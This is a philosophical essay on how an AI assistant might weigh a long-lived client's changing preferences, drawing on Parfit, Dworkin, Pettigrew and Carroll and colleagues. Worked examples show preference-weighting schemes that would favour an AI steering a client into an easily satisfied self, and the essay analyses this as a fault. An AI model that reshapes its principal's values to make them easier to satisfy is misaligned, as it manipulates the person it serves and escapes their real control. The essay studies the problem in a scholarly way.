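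She could keep more of the ties between her at 450 and her at 650 by forgetting selectively. Forgetting every chess game she has ever played would remove very few of them, while forgetting the woods would remove many more. But she is more likely to need a fresh start with whatever has filled most of her life.

An assistant with complete records can only partly make up for forgetting. Ines at 650 could read everything she said at 450, but reading about an experience is not the same as remembering it. Regular reminders might preserve a memory if they started early enough. Once she has forgotten, reading the records is more like reading a very thorough biography.

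### Serving "this person" for 500 years

Suppose Ines, at thirty, tells her AI to "serve this person". Five hundred years later, a woman is living in Ines's body and using her name. What the AI should do depends partly on how the two are related.

| If the woman of 530 is | The AI should treat her as | The money Ines saved | The order about the woods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | The original client | Her own savings | An earlier instruction of her own |
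| Ines to a small degree | A client with weak ties to the one who hired it | Her own savings, though young Ines had less reason to put them aside | An instruction from someone she only partly resembles |
| Someone new | The client's successor | An inheritance | Another person's wish, like a term in a will |

If a much later self is still the same person, the AI knows whom to serve but not which of her preferences to satisfy. Ines at 30 and Ines at 530 would be the same person, yet only one of them wants the woods. Under a physical theory of identity, the AI could use a brain scan to confirm that the woman is Ines, not an impostor, and that the savings are hers, but it wouldn't learn what she wants.

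If what matters comes in degrees, the AI might reasonably give an old instruction less authority as the connection between the earlier and later selves weakens. But it should not care less about the later woman. Even if her connectedness to Ines at thirty is only 0.1, her toothache is just as bad, and she is fully connected to herself. That figure measures how much young Ines had at stake in the later woman's life, and perhaps how far Ines could speak for her.

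If the woman of 530 is not the same person as Ines at thirty, she is more like a descendant. People can leave money to their descendants with conditions attached, and few would say that a great-great-granddaughter may do as she pleases with land held in trust. But living in an ancestor's house does not bind her to that ancestor's promises. Medical consent that Ines gave at thirty would not cover the older woman. The AI would be a trustee for the younger woman and an assistant to the older one, and it should tell the older one so.

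The comparison with a descendant isn't perfect. A descendant usually inherits after somebody has died, but nobody dies here, and there is no day on which the AI can stop serving one person and start serving the next. Ines at thirty can also hurt the later woman in ways she couldn't hurt anyone else, for example by ruining the lungs they will share. Parfit discusses a boy who starts smoking, knowing but hardly caring that he may suffer for it fifty years later. Parfit thinks we can criticise the boy on moral grounds, because he is treating his future self as it would be wrong to treat another person.

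So the AI has good reason to keep the 530-year-old woman fed, healthy and out of pain whichever account is correct. It can also refuse if young Ines wants to gamble away the medical fund because the loser will be somebody else. The accounts differ on the woods and on how much of the money the later woman may spend on the town.

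## When earlier and later preferences conflict

Suppose that Ines at two hundred is the same person who gave the order about the woods, or close enough that the order still counts as hers. Her AI then has two conflicting instructions from one client. In small matters, the later instruction takes priority. If a customer orders soup and then asks for salad, the waiter brings salad. But the woods mattered far more to Ines than a choice of meal, and she may have meant her order to hold even if she changed her mind.

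### The Russian nobleman

Parfit describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he asks her to promise that she never will. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he no longer exists. By middle age he has lost them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

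The young man can claim that he foresaw exactly this and took precautions, while the older man can claim that he is of sound mind and entitled to undo his own arrangement. The wife has given her word, and she may feel that agreeing to undo it would betray the man she married. The peasants may also have a claim if they have heard about the document and made plans.

Parfit says most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from a promise they made to him, whatever the promise says. He compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat. A friend who promised never to give a smoker cigarettes can refuse when the smoker begs for one, because addiction clouds his judgement, but the older Russian's judgement is clear. His wife can refuse him only if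 she thinks of her promise as made to somebody else, a young man who has in a sense died.

The example therefore supports the young man only if the two selves count as different people, at least for promises. If Ines at two hundred is the same person she was at thirty, her AI is in the same position as the general's troops.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a smaller example. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. Alice may be more like the smoker than the general, since her craving could pass by tomorrow. Ines's wish to clear the woods is more settled than Alice's craving.

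In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) argues that the example fails even if the selves are separate. Parfit thinks people's promises can bind only themselves, but the young man is signing away land that a later self will inherit, so he is binding someone else. The wife will also have changed over twenty years, and her promise may no longer bind her. And if losing his ideals was like dying, she is now his widow, not the wife whose consent the document requires.

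Beck also points out that the older man has kept many of his memories and traits, and that the wife made her promise to her whole husband, not only to the socialist in him. So he has some right to release her from it. The same goes for Ines, who has probably kept a good deal besides her love of the woods. Her AI may have changed more than she has after 170 years of updates.

In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), which contains an earlier version of the example, the young man asks his wife to regard the older man "only as his later self". In *Reasons and Persons* this became "only as his corrupted later self". Part of the example's appeal comes from the young man's particular ideals. "Corrupted" is easy to accept because giving land to peasants is generous. If he had instead been a snob at twenty, signed a document to stop the peasants from ever owning land, and grown kinder since,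 hardly anyone would want his wife to hold him to that document. An AI can't rely on the merit of the earlier ideals in Ines's case unless it is willing to judge whether woods matter more than towns.

### The would-be poet

As a boy, Parfit wanted to be a poet, and he wanted to become one even if he later changed his mind. He made no promise and put nothing in writing. The desire faded, though he never came to think that poetry mattered less. He asks whether his old desire gives him a reason to write poems now.

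The boy wanted this above all else for seventeen years, but the grown man is the one who would have to sit at the desk. A third party has a weaker claim here than the Russian's wife did, because nobody promised the boy anything. An old teacher might remind the man how much he used to care, but she couldn't fairly complain if he did nothing about it.

Parfit thinks most people would find it hard to believe that he has a strong reason to write poems. This may be partly because poems need a poet who wants to write them, whereas peasants can farm land whatever its former owner thinks of socialism. The woods can also survive without Ines's love, as long as somebody looks after them.

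Carter (2022) gives a personal example in *Advance Directives*. At eighteen, Carter sang and wrote songs in a band and was certain that life would be incomplete without the chance of a career in music. Carter later gave up this belief, partly because Carter had become able to notice how bad the music was.

Carter stopped believing in the ambition, whereas Parfit still believed in poetry but came to want other things. Ines's AI could ask her which has happened to her. If she now thinks she overrated the woods, she has rejected the reason for her order. If she still thinks they are worth protecting but has other things to do, she may be happy to hand the woods over to someone who loves them and build the town somewhere else.

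### When either choice leads to regret

Carroll and colleagues turn Parfit's wish into a problem for an AI. In their version, Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but if he became a poet, he would come to dislike it and want his old life back.

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, uses marriage as an example of the same problem. Someone knows that if she marries she will prefer to be single, and that if she stays single she will prefer to be married. Asking what she will want later doesn't help, because the answer depends on what she does now. Bykvist argues that a person's feelings about a life count only if she has them while leading it.

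Suppose that Ines, if married, would rate marriage 6 out of 10 and single life 7. If single, she would rate single life 3 and marriage 8. Either way, she would prefer the other life. One way to apply Bykvist's principle is to ignore the 7 and the 8, because in each case she would be rating a life she wasn't leading. That leaves 6 for marriage and 3 for single life, so she should marry.

Bykvist's principle seems sensible if both selves use the scale in the same way, but it is advice about choosing between lives. Ines at thirty and Ines at two hundred disagree about a single life that both have actually led. So the principle would help her more in deciding whether to join the town council at eighty than what to do about the woods.

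### Who should have the last word?

The simplest rule is that the present self decides. Parfit's best argument for it starts from Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If he must give those future values equal weight, he should think twice before signing a petition that might embarrass his conservative middle-aged self. But he believes those values are worthless, so he can't consistently treat them as equal to the values he thinks are right.

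One argument for deferring to his older self is that he will be wiser by then. Parfit replies that if he really expects a particular change of mind to be an improvement, he has in effect already changed his mind. People also don't reliably get wiser. Parfit remarks that many poets choose worse poems with each new edition of their selected works.

This is a good argument about how a person should make up her own mind, but it applies less directly to an assistant. An AI does not have to share Ines's values at either age, so it could give weight to both sets without contradicting itself.

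The main objection to the rule is that every self is the present self at some time. Ines at thirty was the present self when she gave the order, and if her word was final, she could dispose of land that her later selves would need. Parfit compares future selves to future generations, who have no vote. *How should we treat our future selves?* proposes that the later self has a right to an "open present", a claim to pursue her own principles of action. On this view, Ines at thirty may plant trees, but she should hesitate to prevent anyone from ever felling them. Ines at two hundred has a similar duty to Ines at four hundred, who couldn't get an old wood back once it was felled.

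Temporal neutrality is the view that the date of a preference does not affect how much it counts. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that "equal and impartial concern for all parts of one's conscious life" was central to the ordinary idea of rationality. The best argument for neutrality is that dates in themselves seem irrelevant, since a toothache next year will hurt as much as one tomorrow. For Nagel's young man, neutrality would mean treating his present and future values alike as preferences, and keeping open the paths to eventual respectability.

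Sidgwick was talking about feelings, though. Nobody can improve feelings that are over, but it is still possible to satisfy an old preference. Parfit imagines spending fifty years paying into a fund to save Venice, because he wants the city to survive and wants to be one of the people who saved it. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring about Venice. If all times count equally, and desires count for more when they last longer, his fifty years of wanting to save Venice could outweigh everything he will want in the few years he has left. It would then be irrational for him to stop paying, which is hard to accept.

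A defender of neutrality could reply that all parts of Ines's life are equally hers. Parfit agrees, but doesn't think much follows from this. A man's children, his distant cousins and the birds outside his window are all equally his relatives in the sense that they share an ancestor with him, but that doesn't entitle the birds to an equal share of his money.

Many people will want to give future preferences the same weight as present ones but disregard past preferences that the person has lost. The best argument for this view is that it gives the right answer about the poems and about most childhood plans to drive trains. Parfit objects that it is hard to justify treating the past and the future so differently. If Ines can ignore what she used to want because she doesn't want it now, why should she care about what she will want later, which she doesn't want now either?

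One possible answer is that her future self will experience the results, while her past self won't. This reasoning is convincing for pensions and dental care, but less so for the woods if young Ines wanted them to stand whether or not she would be there.

The wishes of the dead raise a further difficulty because they are also past preferences, yet people often respect them. Someone who thinks that preferences stop counting once they are lost can reply that only a living person can set her own wish aside, for whatever reason. This may be a better reply than saying that the dead never changed their minds, since Parfit didn't change his mind about the worth of poetry either.

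The remaining view makes an exception for ideals, the values a person holds because she thinks they are right. The young Russian thought the peasants ought to have the land, and that his older self would be wrong to disagree. If he committed himself to this and other people relied on it, losing interest later doesn't obviously cancel the commitment. The main objection is that later selves have ideals too. Ines at two hundred may think her town deserves the land, and her earlier ideal isn't better just because it came first.

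| | Lost preferences | Future preferences | The Russian's land | Parfit's poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present self decides | Count only if she gives them weight now | Count only if she gives them weight now | He keeps it | He need not write |
| All times count equally | Count fully | Count fully | It depends how strongly and how long he held each wish | He has a strong reason to write |
| Lost preferences lapse | Don't count | Count fully | He keeps it | He need not write |
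| Past ideals can bind | Count if they were ideals | Count unless an earlier ideal rules them out | The peasants get it | He need not write, unless poetry was an ideal he had committed himself to |

### Advance directives in dementia

Hospitals face a version of this conflict when a patient has left an advance directive, which is an instruction about her care for when she can no longer decide for herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the usual legal approach. Doctors follow a patient's decisions while she has the capacity to make them. Once she loses that capacity, they follow her directive if she left one. If she didn't, someone tries to work out what she would have decided, and if that is impossible, they do what is best for her. The patient's earlier preferences therefore tend to prevail over her later ones, but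 only after she has lost the ability to decide.

The standard example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. According to Carter, she painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no particular order. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines that Margo had signed a directive years earlier refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. If she now needs life-saving treatment, should her doctors let her die?

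Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, notes that we let people act against what they themselves take to be their interests, as many smokers do. He concludes that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values, not just because they usually know what is good for them. A person with severe dementia can no longer shape her life this way, so he thinks respect for her autonomy requires her doctors to follow the last decision she made while she could.

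Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one. If the man pleads for blood while he is competent, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But if he demands blood because an accident has temporarily deranged him, and he will be appalled once he recovers, giving it to him would violate his autonomy. He will regret the transfusion in both cases, so what matters is whether he was competent when he changed his mind.

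Dworkin admits that the consequences are austere. Doctors may have to let a patient die even though she is begging to live. He allows that they might treat her anyway because refusing would be inhumane, but he says treating her would still violate her autonomy.

Dworkin also requires that the person actually made a decision. One family persuaded a judge to end a patient's care by arguing that he had always loved physical activity and would not have wanted to live without it. For Dworkin, that may be evidence of what is best for the patient, but it isn't a choice the patient made. If Ines at thirty had never said what should happen to the woods after she stopped caring about them, her AI could not invent an instruction from her old letters.

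Rebecca Dresser favors an incompetent patient's present interests over the preferences the patient held earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her basic argument is that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future, so it cannot serve interests the patient no longer has. In *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients*, Dresser argued that courts and legislatures had strayed from their professed concern for incompetent patients. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argued that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life.

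Dworkin's reply distinguishes two kinds of interest. Experiential interests concern how life feels, and they do expire, so there is no point in giving an old woman a doll because she liked dolls at six. Critical interests concern the success of what a person values. A sailor may have a critical interest in the survival of his wooden boat, for example, and people can look after it for his sake even when he is dead. Dworkin thinks Margo's doctors can likewise still spare her a kind of life that she thought degrading.

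This is a good answer to the claim that we can no longer serve past interests, but it doesn't show that those interests should outweigh Margo's enjoyment of her painting. Following the directive would end Margo's life, whereas keeping the boat doesn't harm the dead sailor.

Agnieszka Jaworska's position lies between theirs. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) argues that some people with dementia can still value things, and so still have critical interests of their own. On her account, people who value something, rather than merely want it, think they are right to value it, base their sense of self-worth on it, and care about it apart from any experience it gives them. A woman with moderate Alzheimer's might have lost her old attachment to independence but still value her family in this sense. If she is too confused to act on that value alone, Jaworska thinks others should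 help her live by the values she has now, instead of holding her to those she has lost.

That seems the most persuasive of the three views where it applies, because it rests on Dworkin's own reason for respecting people's choices, which covers more people than he allowed. It leaves open what to do for a patient who enjoys herself but no longer values anything. Jaworska later argued that, for such a patient, a strong interest in staying alive can outweigh even a fairly serious earlier wish to die. One of her reasons is that senility at the end of a successful life can do only limited damage to the story of that life.

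### Self-binding directives

A self-binding directive in psychiatry, also known as a Ulysses contract, is closer to the Russian's document. In it, a person with an illness such as bipolar disorder asks doctors to treat her during a future episode even if she refuses at the time. She may know from experience that mania feels like excellent health and that she will spend her savings while manic. Dutch mental health law provides for such directives.

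Dworkin's two versions of the Jehovah's Witness case suggest that a patient's earlier decision to be treated still stands if mania has taken away her ability to live by her values, but not if she changed her mind while well. The difficult cases come at the start of an episode, when she may still understand everything the doctors tell her. Treatment would do the most good then, before she has spent her savings, but the case for overriding her is also weakest.

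Advance directives for mania have an advantage over those for dementia because an episode of mania usually ends. After she recovers, the patient can say whether she is glad the doctors followed her instructions, and she can rewrite them. Her approval isn't conclusive, since she may just have returned to the views she held when she signed. But she now knows what it is like to be overruled, which she may not have known when she first signed.

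### How Ines differs from the patients

Ines at two hundred is not ill, so her AI has no recovery to wait for. Dworkin defends a person's past decisions only if he "did not change his mind while he was still in charge" of his life. Ines changed her mind while she was still competent, so one of the strongest defences of the earlier self in medical ethics supports the older Ines here. If she developed severe dementia at five hundred, her AI should look for the last relevant decision she made while competent, which might date from when she was 480.

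Ines at two hundred is also better informed than Ines at thirty, who gave the order. Someone who signs a directive about dementia has never had it, and a patient with severe dementia may not remember what she used to value or why, so neither is well placed to compare the two states. Ines at two hundred has loved both the woods and her town, while at thirty she knew only the woods. This removes one common reason for trusting the earlier self, which is that she could see the situation more clearly. It doesn't prove that the later Ines has better values. She may have forgotten what the woods used to mean to her, and a person can know a great deal about a town and still be wrong to flatten a forest for it.

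Ines also has much more time left than most people covered by a directive about dementia, which usually applies to a few years at the end of a long life. On Bostrom's assumption, her yearly risk of death never rises, so at two hundred she can still expect another 1,400 years.

When a person's earlier wishes conflict with her interests in severe dementia, McMahan sides with the earlier self, partly because that self represents the longer and more substantial part of the life. In Ines's case the later selves represent that part, so this reason favors them instead. Jaworska's remark that a final period can do only limited damage doesn't apply to Ines, because most of her life comes after thirty.

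The order Ines gave at thirty can still matter in other ways. If she gave the land to a trust when she bought it, it is no longer hers to clear. Neighbours may have bought cottages because she promised them that the trees would stay. Other people have these claims against Ines at any age, whether or not her younger self has authority over her.

If the land is still hers and she has made no promises to anyone, her AI should do what she asks, unless it helped change her mind, which raises a separate problem. It can first remind her what she wanted at thirty and ask whether the town could build on the fields instead, because an old wood might take centuries to grow back and she may want it again at four hundred.

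## Giving weights to past, present and future selves

Ines's AI could also give weight to all her past, present and future selves, instead of treating one self's values as final. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, published as a book in 2019, Pettigrew (2018) works out how a person might do this for herself. He had spent years wondering whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. He treats a person as something like a company that outlasts its managers. The present self is the current chief executive, and decides on behalf of past and future selves.

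### The weighted sum

For each thing a person might do, Pettigrew considers the ways her life could then go. Every self she would have in such a life gives the whole of it a score, its utility, for how strongly that self wants things to be that way. The value of an act $a$ is

$$V(a)=\sum_s P_a(s)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_{s,i}\,U_{s,i}(s)$$

Here $s$ is one way things could go, and $P_a(s)$ is the probability the present self gives it if she does $a$. $U_{s,i}(s)$ is the score that the self at time $i$ gives $s$, and $\alpha_{s,i}$ is that self's weight. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1 for each $s$. She should choose the act with the highest value.

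The formula uses only the present self's probabilities. Pettigrew argues that all the selves want accurate beliefs, so past and future selves have no complaint if the present self uses the best beliefs she has, though they would if she used only her own desires.

He defends averaging by arguing that a compromise should be no further from anyone's view than it has to be. For example, if three friends score the cinema 3, 8 and 6, and darts 6, 9 and 3, then a group score of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts is a poor compromise, because 6 and 4 would be closer to all three friends' views. On the ordinary measure of distance, any compromise that isn't a weighted average has this fault. But a weighted average can give one person all the weight, so the argument doesn't rule out the present self ignoring the past and future selves.

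Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or a police officer. Conservation work scores 5 with her now and would still score 5 later. Police work scores only 3 now, but it would teach her to value conformity, and she would then give it 10. If she ignores her past and gives her present self weight $\alpha$, police work wins when

$$3\alpha+10(1-\alpha)>5$$

which means when $\alpha$ is below 5/7. She should join the police unless her present self gets more than about 71% of the weight.

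### Forests, music and contentment

Suppose another client, Oskar, will live for four centuries. He starts out caring most about restoring forests (values A). Left to himself, he will drift after the first century towards making music (values B). His AI could instead spend that first century steering him towards values C, which easy pleasures satisfy completely. The table shows how a century of each plan scores under each set of values.

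| What the AI does | A: forests | B: music | C: easily pleased |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Restores forest throughout | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Steers him towards C | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Follows his drift, first century | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Follows his drift, each later century | 1 | 8 | 2 |

We can count each century as one self and let each self judge the whole life. If the AI restores forest throughout, the first self gives the life 4 × 10 = 40 and each of the three music-loving selves gives it 4 × 2 = 8. With equal weights, the life scores (40 + 8 + 8 + 8)/4 = 16. The weights could instead halve each century, to give 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15.

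| Plan | Equal weights | Weights that halve each century |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 12 | 12 |
| Forest throughout | 16 | 25.1 |
| Following his drift | 22.75 | 19.1 |
| Steering | 30 | 18.7 |

Steering Oskar into becoming someone easy to please scores highest with equal weights, while forests for four hundred years score highest with halving weights. Following him, which is probably what most people would want from an assistant, doesn't come first under either weighting, and it can't as long as the first self's weight is the same under every plan. Steering comes first if that weight is below about 44%, and forests come first if it is above. Following comes first only if the AI rules out steering and the first self gets less than 40%.

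Even "equal weights" is ambiguous, because the scores depend on how the same life is divided into selves. Oskar's values are the same throughout the last three centuries, so one could count those centuries as a single self and give it half the weight. Forest then scores 24, steering 20 and following 19.5.

### Putting different selves on one scale

The first table assumes that a 10 from the forest-lover represents as strong a desire as a 10 from the contented self. Pettigrew uses gambles to measure a single self's desires, with the worst outcome scored 0 and the best 10. If Oskar would be equally happy with getting an outcome for sure or taking a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst, that outcome scores 7.5. But the end points are arbitrary, so each self has its own scale. Pettigrew compares averaging scores from different selves to calculating the Earth's mean temperature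 from Celsius readings in the north and Fahrenheit readings in the south.

One remedy is to set every self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at the same maximum. In Oskar's case, the music-lover's favourite of the four plans scores only 26, while the other selves' favourites score 40. Stretching the music-lover's scores to match would raise the score for following to 33.25 under equal weights, which would move it ahead of steering. Pettigrew rejects the rule because it lets imagination change how much people want things. A man who kept imagining worse tortures would lower the bottom of his scale, and this would raise the utility of a lemon ice cream.

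He also considers asking the present self to imagine being each of the others, but doubts that someone without children can imagine being their future self as a parent. Aneri also can't simply find something that she wants equally before and after she changes. Even chocolate ice cream doesn't work, because once she is a police officer, every complete life that contains the ice cream also contains a career she has come to like more.

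Comparing gaps between scores isn't enough. We also have to settle where zero is, because different plans lead to different selves. If the same selves existed whatever Oskar did, adding 10 to all of one self's scores would raise every plan equally. But the contented selves exist only if the AI steers him, so adding 10 to their scores raises steering from 30 to 37.5 and leaves the other plans unchanged.

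Pettigrew's own solution is to match a change in a desire over time with a gap between two desires that the person already knows. At 150, Oskar might judge that his desire for a life among forests has weakened by exactly as much as he used to prefer oak forest to pine plantation. Two such matches fix the zero and the size of the units.

This seems fair to ask of someone who remembers what he used to want. It is harder over centuries, because a man of 350 may have to rely on a chain of comparisons between neighbouring selves. If he linked ten comparisons and each overstated the scale by 5%, the combined result would be 63% too high. A self whose values an AI had engineered might be an even worse judge.

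Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, objects to using gambles to measure desire, because the method assumes that a chance of something matters only because of the thing it is a chance of. Mountaineers don't seem to think this way, since a climb without danger would be a different and lesser experience for them. Randell argues that big life changes, such as becoming a teacher, can also be valuable partly because they might go wrong. Pettigrew accepts that gambles sometimes mismeasure desire, as a thermometer sometimes misreads temperature, but thinks they usually work. Randell replies that life-changing choices are not the usual case. The objection doesn't refute the weighted sum, because Pettigrew takes strengths of desire to be real whether or not gambles reveal them. But an AI that relied on gambles could put the wrong numbers into the sum.

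The result can also depend on how finely the person describes the outcomes, an objection Pettigrew takes from Hild's work on group decisions. In his example, adopting a girl called Sophie scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. He then splits adoption into two outcomes, depending on whether Sophie is an introvert or an extrovert, and supposes that his preferences between them will shift as he gets to know her. With equal weights, adoption now scores 0, so he should stay childless. Pettigrew answers that outcomes should be described in enough detail to cover everything any of his selves will ever care about. This is demanding even for one adoption, and Oskar's AI would have to know in his first century which details of a musician's life will matter to him in his fourth.

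### When later selves outnumber the present one

Pettigrew notes that people choose careers early, so the selves who will live with the choice far outnumber those who came before it. The imbalance is extreme in a very long life. If Oskar lived for fourteen centuries, roughly the average on Bostrom's assumption, weighting his selves equally would give the first one 7% of the say. Forest throughout would then score 36, following would score about 100, and steering would score 130.

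This could be fair. Oskar will need thirteen times as much food over the thirteen later centuries as in the first, and an AI that set aside less would be neglecting most of his life. The case for giving each self equal weight is weaker when the selves disagree about what is worth doing, because the music-loving selves aren't right about forests just because there are more of them.

If a life never ends, giving every self the same weight would make each weight zero, and zeros can't add up to 1. The AI could instead average over the first $n$ centuries and let $n$ grow. Whole-life scores would then grow without limit, so the AI would have to compare scores per century, which approach 2 for forest, 8 for following and 10 for steering. Oskar's first century would have no effect on the result.

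Weights that halve each century do add up to 1 even in an endless life:

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{8}+\cdots=1$$

The first self then always has half the total weight, and the self living in the tenth century has about 0.1%, even in decisions about whether that century should be miserable.

Oskar will die eventually, so the sum over his selves is finite, but the number of selves can still cause problems. Pettigrew assumes for simplicity that a person has the same number of selves whatever happens, and admits that a complete theory would have to drop this assumption. An AI deciding whether to pay for risky rejuvenation treatment could not rely on it, because the treatment might leave Oskar with one more self or with thirteen.

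### When the choice decides which selves exist

Oskar's contented selves get three of the four votes only because the AI created them. The standard for judging a life depends on the choice, as in the marriage example, which Bykvist also uses in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*.

In Pettigrew's formula, each possible self scores only the life it would lead. He defends this with a choice between two menus. The first comes with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. The second comes with a pill that makes you hate both but hate the ice cream slightly less, and then you get the ice cream. Either way, you would prefer the ice cream. Pettigrew thinks you should obviously take the first menu, because you will love what you get.

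He is surely right about the sorbet. But an AI that steers Oskar also gives him a preference and then satisfies it. Nobody's present self has much at stake in sorbet, while Oskar cares about forests more than anything. If his first self has little weight, how much he cares barely affects the formula's result.

Asking Oskar afterwards wouldn't help either, because the contented Oskar would be glad the AI had steered him and the musician would be glad it hadn't. Pettigrew argues that "I'll be glad I did it" is never enough to justify a choice, partly because it leaves out what the person wants now. The same problem affects Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's test for nudges, which is whether people approve of a nudge by their own standards. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses the worry that people may approve only because the nudge changed their values.

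Pettigrew himself raises the strongest objection to equal weights, which he calls the Stoic objection. Suppose someone in an oppressive society can either work to reform it or teach herself to like it. If reform would achieve only a little and she could come to like oppression a lot, then under equal weights she should teach herself to like it, which he finds intolerable. He thinks that even in harmless cases, we would suspect that a person who gave up her values so easily had never really held them.

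### Weights that favour the present

Pettigrew's remedy is to let the weights depend on how closely another self is connected to the present one. He discusses three kinds of connection.

Pettigrew argues that we can owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for us, whereas the philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide partly based on what one wanted ten years ago. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine always wanted to play in a band and now wants to study physics. If her younger selves stayed at home studying so that she would have the choice, she owes their wishes some weight, much as a granddaughter might owe something to a grandmother who worked to pay for the family's education. Likewise, if Oskar's first self went without comforts to save the money that later buys his pianos, the musician may owe him a few trees.

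Selves can also share memories, beliefs or values. Shared values do the most to answer the Stoic objection. Pettigrew suggests measuring the distance between two selves' scores for the outcomes that matter to the decision. Across Oskar's four possible lives, the forest-lover is 34.5 from the music-lover and 57 from the contented self, so steering would create selves with less weight.

He gives no formula for turning distance into weight. As an illustration, if each music-loving self gets 60% of the first self's weight and each contented self gets 10%, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1, following scores 21.4, forest 19.4, doing nothing 12 and steering 9.2. Following can win here because the first self's weight is no longer the same under every plan. But if the music-lovers get only 40%, forest wins again, by 22.5 to 20.1.

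An AI might try to make up for the contented selves' low weight by making them enjoy life ten times as much. Pettigrew answers a similar worry about a man called Fernando, who now wants to give money to charity but whose retired self will want to keep it. The more extreme the retired self's desires become, the further they are from Fernando's present ones, and the less weight they get. This answer works only if the weight falls about as fast as the desire grows. If the contented selves kept their 10% weight, steering would score 92.

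A deeper problem with favouring the present self is that the present self changes. Under halving weights, Oskar should at first choose forest for all four centuries, and he might pay a lawyer to bind the land. At 100 he is a music-lover. Even if he then gives his first self half as much weight as his present one, following beats forest by 23.1 to 15.1, so he will pay the lawyer again to undo the arrangement. He will have paid two fees for a life he could have had without paying either.

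The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that anyone open to this kind of loss is irrational. He is criticizing Parfit's view that we may care less about selves we are less connected to, but Pettigrew sees that the argument also threatens his own theory. Pettigrew replies that being open to a loss differs from choosing one, and that a person may have no reason to expect the particular series of offers that would lead to the loss. He adds that the only principled way to keep the weights fixed for life is to make them equal, which would leave people feeling alienated from their own decisions.

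The reply about unlikely offers is weaker for Oskar than for most people, since in four centuries he will have many chances to sign things he later regrets. Still, two legal fees are a small loss compared with what equal weights recommend. If he never binds the land, an AI that always uses his present weights will restore forest in the first century and support his music afterwards. This is the life of following his drift, which did not rank first under any fixed weights in the original comparison.

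### Who chooses the weights?

Pettigrew thinks rationality only loosely constrains the weights. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he compares a person's duties to her other selves with her duties to fellow citizens. He thinks she must give some weight to the future selves her decision affects and to past selves whose sacrifices helped her, but that this leaves "a lot of wiggle room".

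In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) thinks Pettigrew's theory leaves so much room in choosing weights that it gives little practical guidance. She also questions whether weights should depend on how close a self's values are to one's present values. In the book, Fernando wants to give to charity now but will later want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will later want to give to charity. Closeness favours Fernanda's present self, who wants the portraits, but it seems at least as reasonable to favour the more generous self she will become.

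Pettigrew's theory allows this, as Burri says, because Pettigrew never claimed to list every consideration that could affect the weights. But an AI that gave more weight to morally better selves would have to judge which selves those were, which may be easy for portraits and charity but is much harder for forests and music.

An individual can tolerate leaving the weights loose, and doing so may even reflect how hard such choices are. But an assistant needs specific weights, and somebody has to choose them. If Oskar does, he will choose as a forest-lover at age thirty and as a musician at 150, so his present self will still get its way, indirectly. If the developer does, its choice between equal and halving weights could determine how a client's next three centuries go.

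The AI could ask Oskar which of these people he would be willing to become, which is simpler than asking him for a set of weights. Strohmaier (2021), reviewing Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, suggests that readers may want more than the book's three pages on higher-order utilities, which measure how much a person wants to have one set of desires instead of another. Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness but wishes he cared a little more about fun. Oskar at thirty might likewise wish he cared a little more about music, but be horrified by the thought of becoming easily pleased. The score table leaves out that difference because it records the forest-lover's opinion of each life, but not of the people who would live it.

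## Preference targets for an AI that can change what people want

Pettigrew's formula is for people making choices about their own lives. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of an AI that chooses for someone else and can also change what that person wants. They used it to compare eight preference targets and found a fault in every one. Some give the AI a reason to change people in ways they may not want, and others allow it to do almost nothing.

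### A model in which the person can change

AI researchers often model decisions as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI chooses actions by a rule called a policy. The best policy has the highest expected total score over some number of steps, called the horizon. The reward function stays the same throughout.

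Carroll and colleagues replace that single reward function with a family of them, one for each condition $\theta$ that the person's mind might be in. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. If the world is in state $s_t$, the person is in condition $\theta_t$ and the AI takes action $a_t$, the probability of what comes next is

$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

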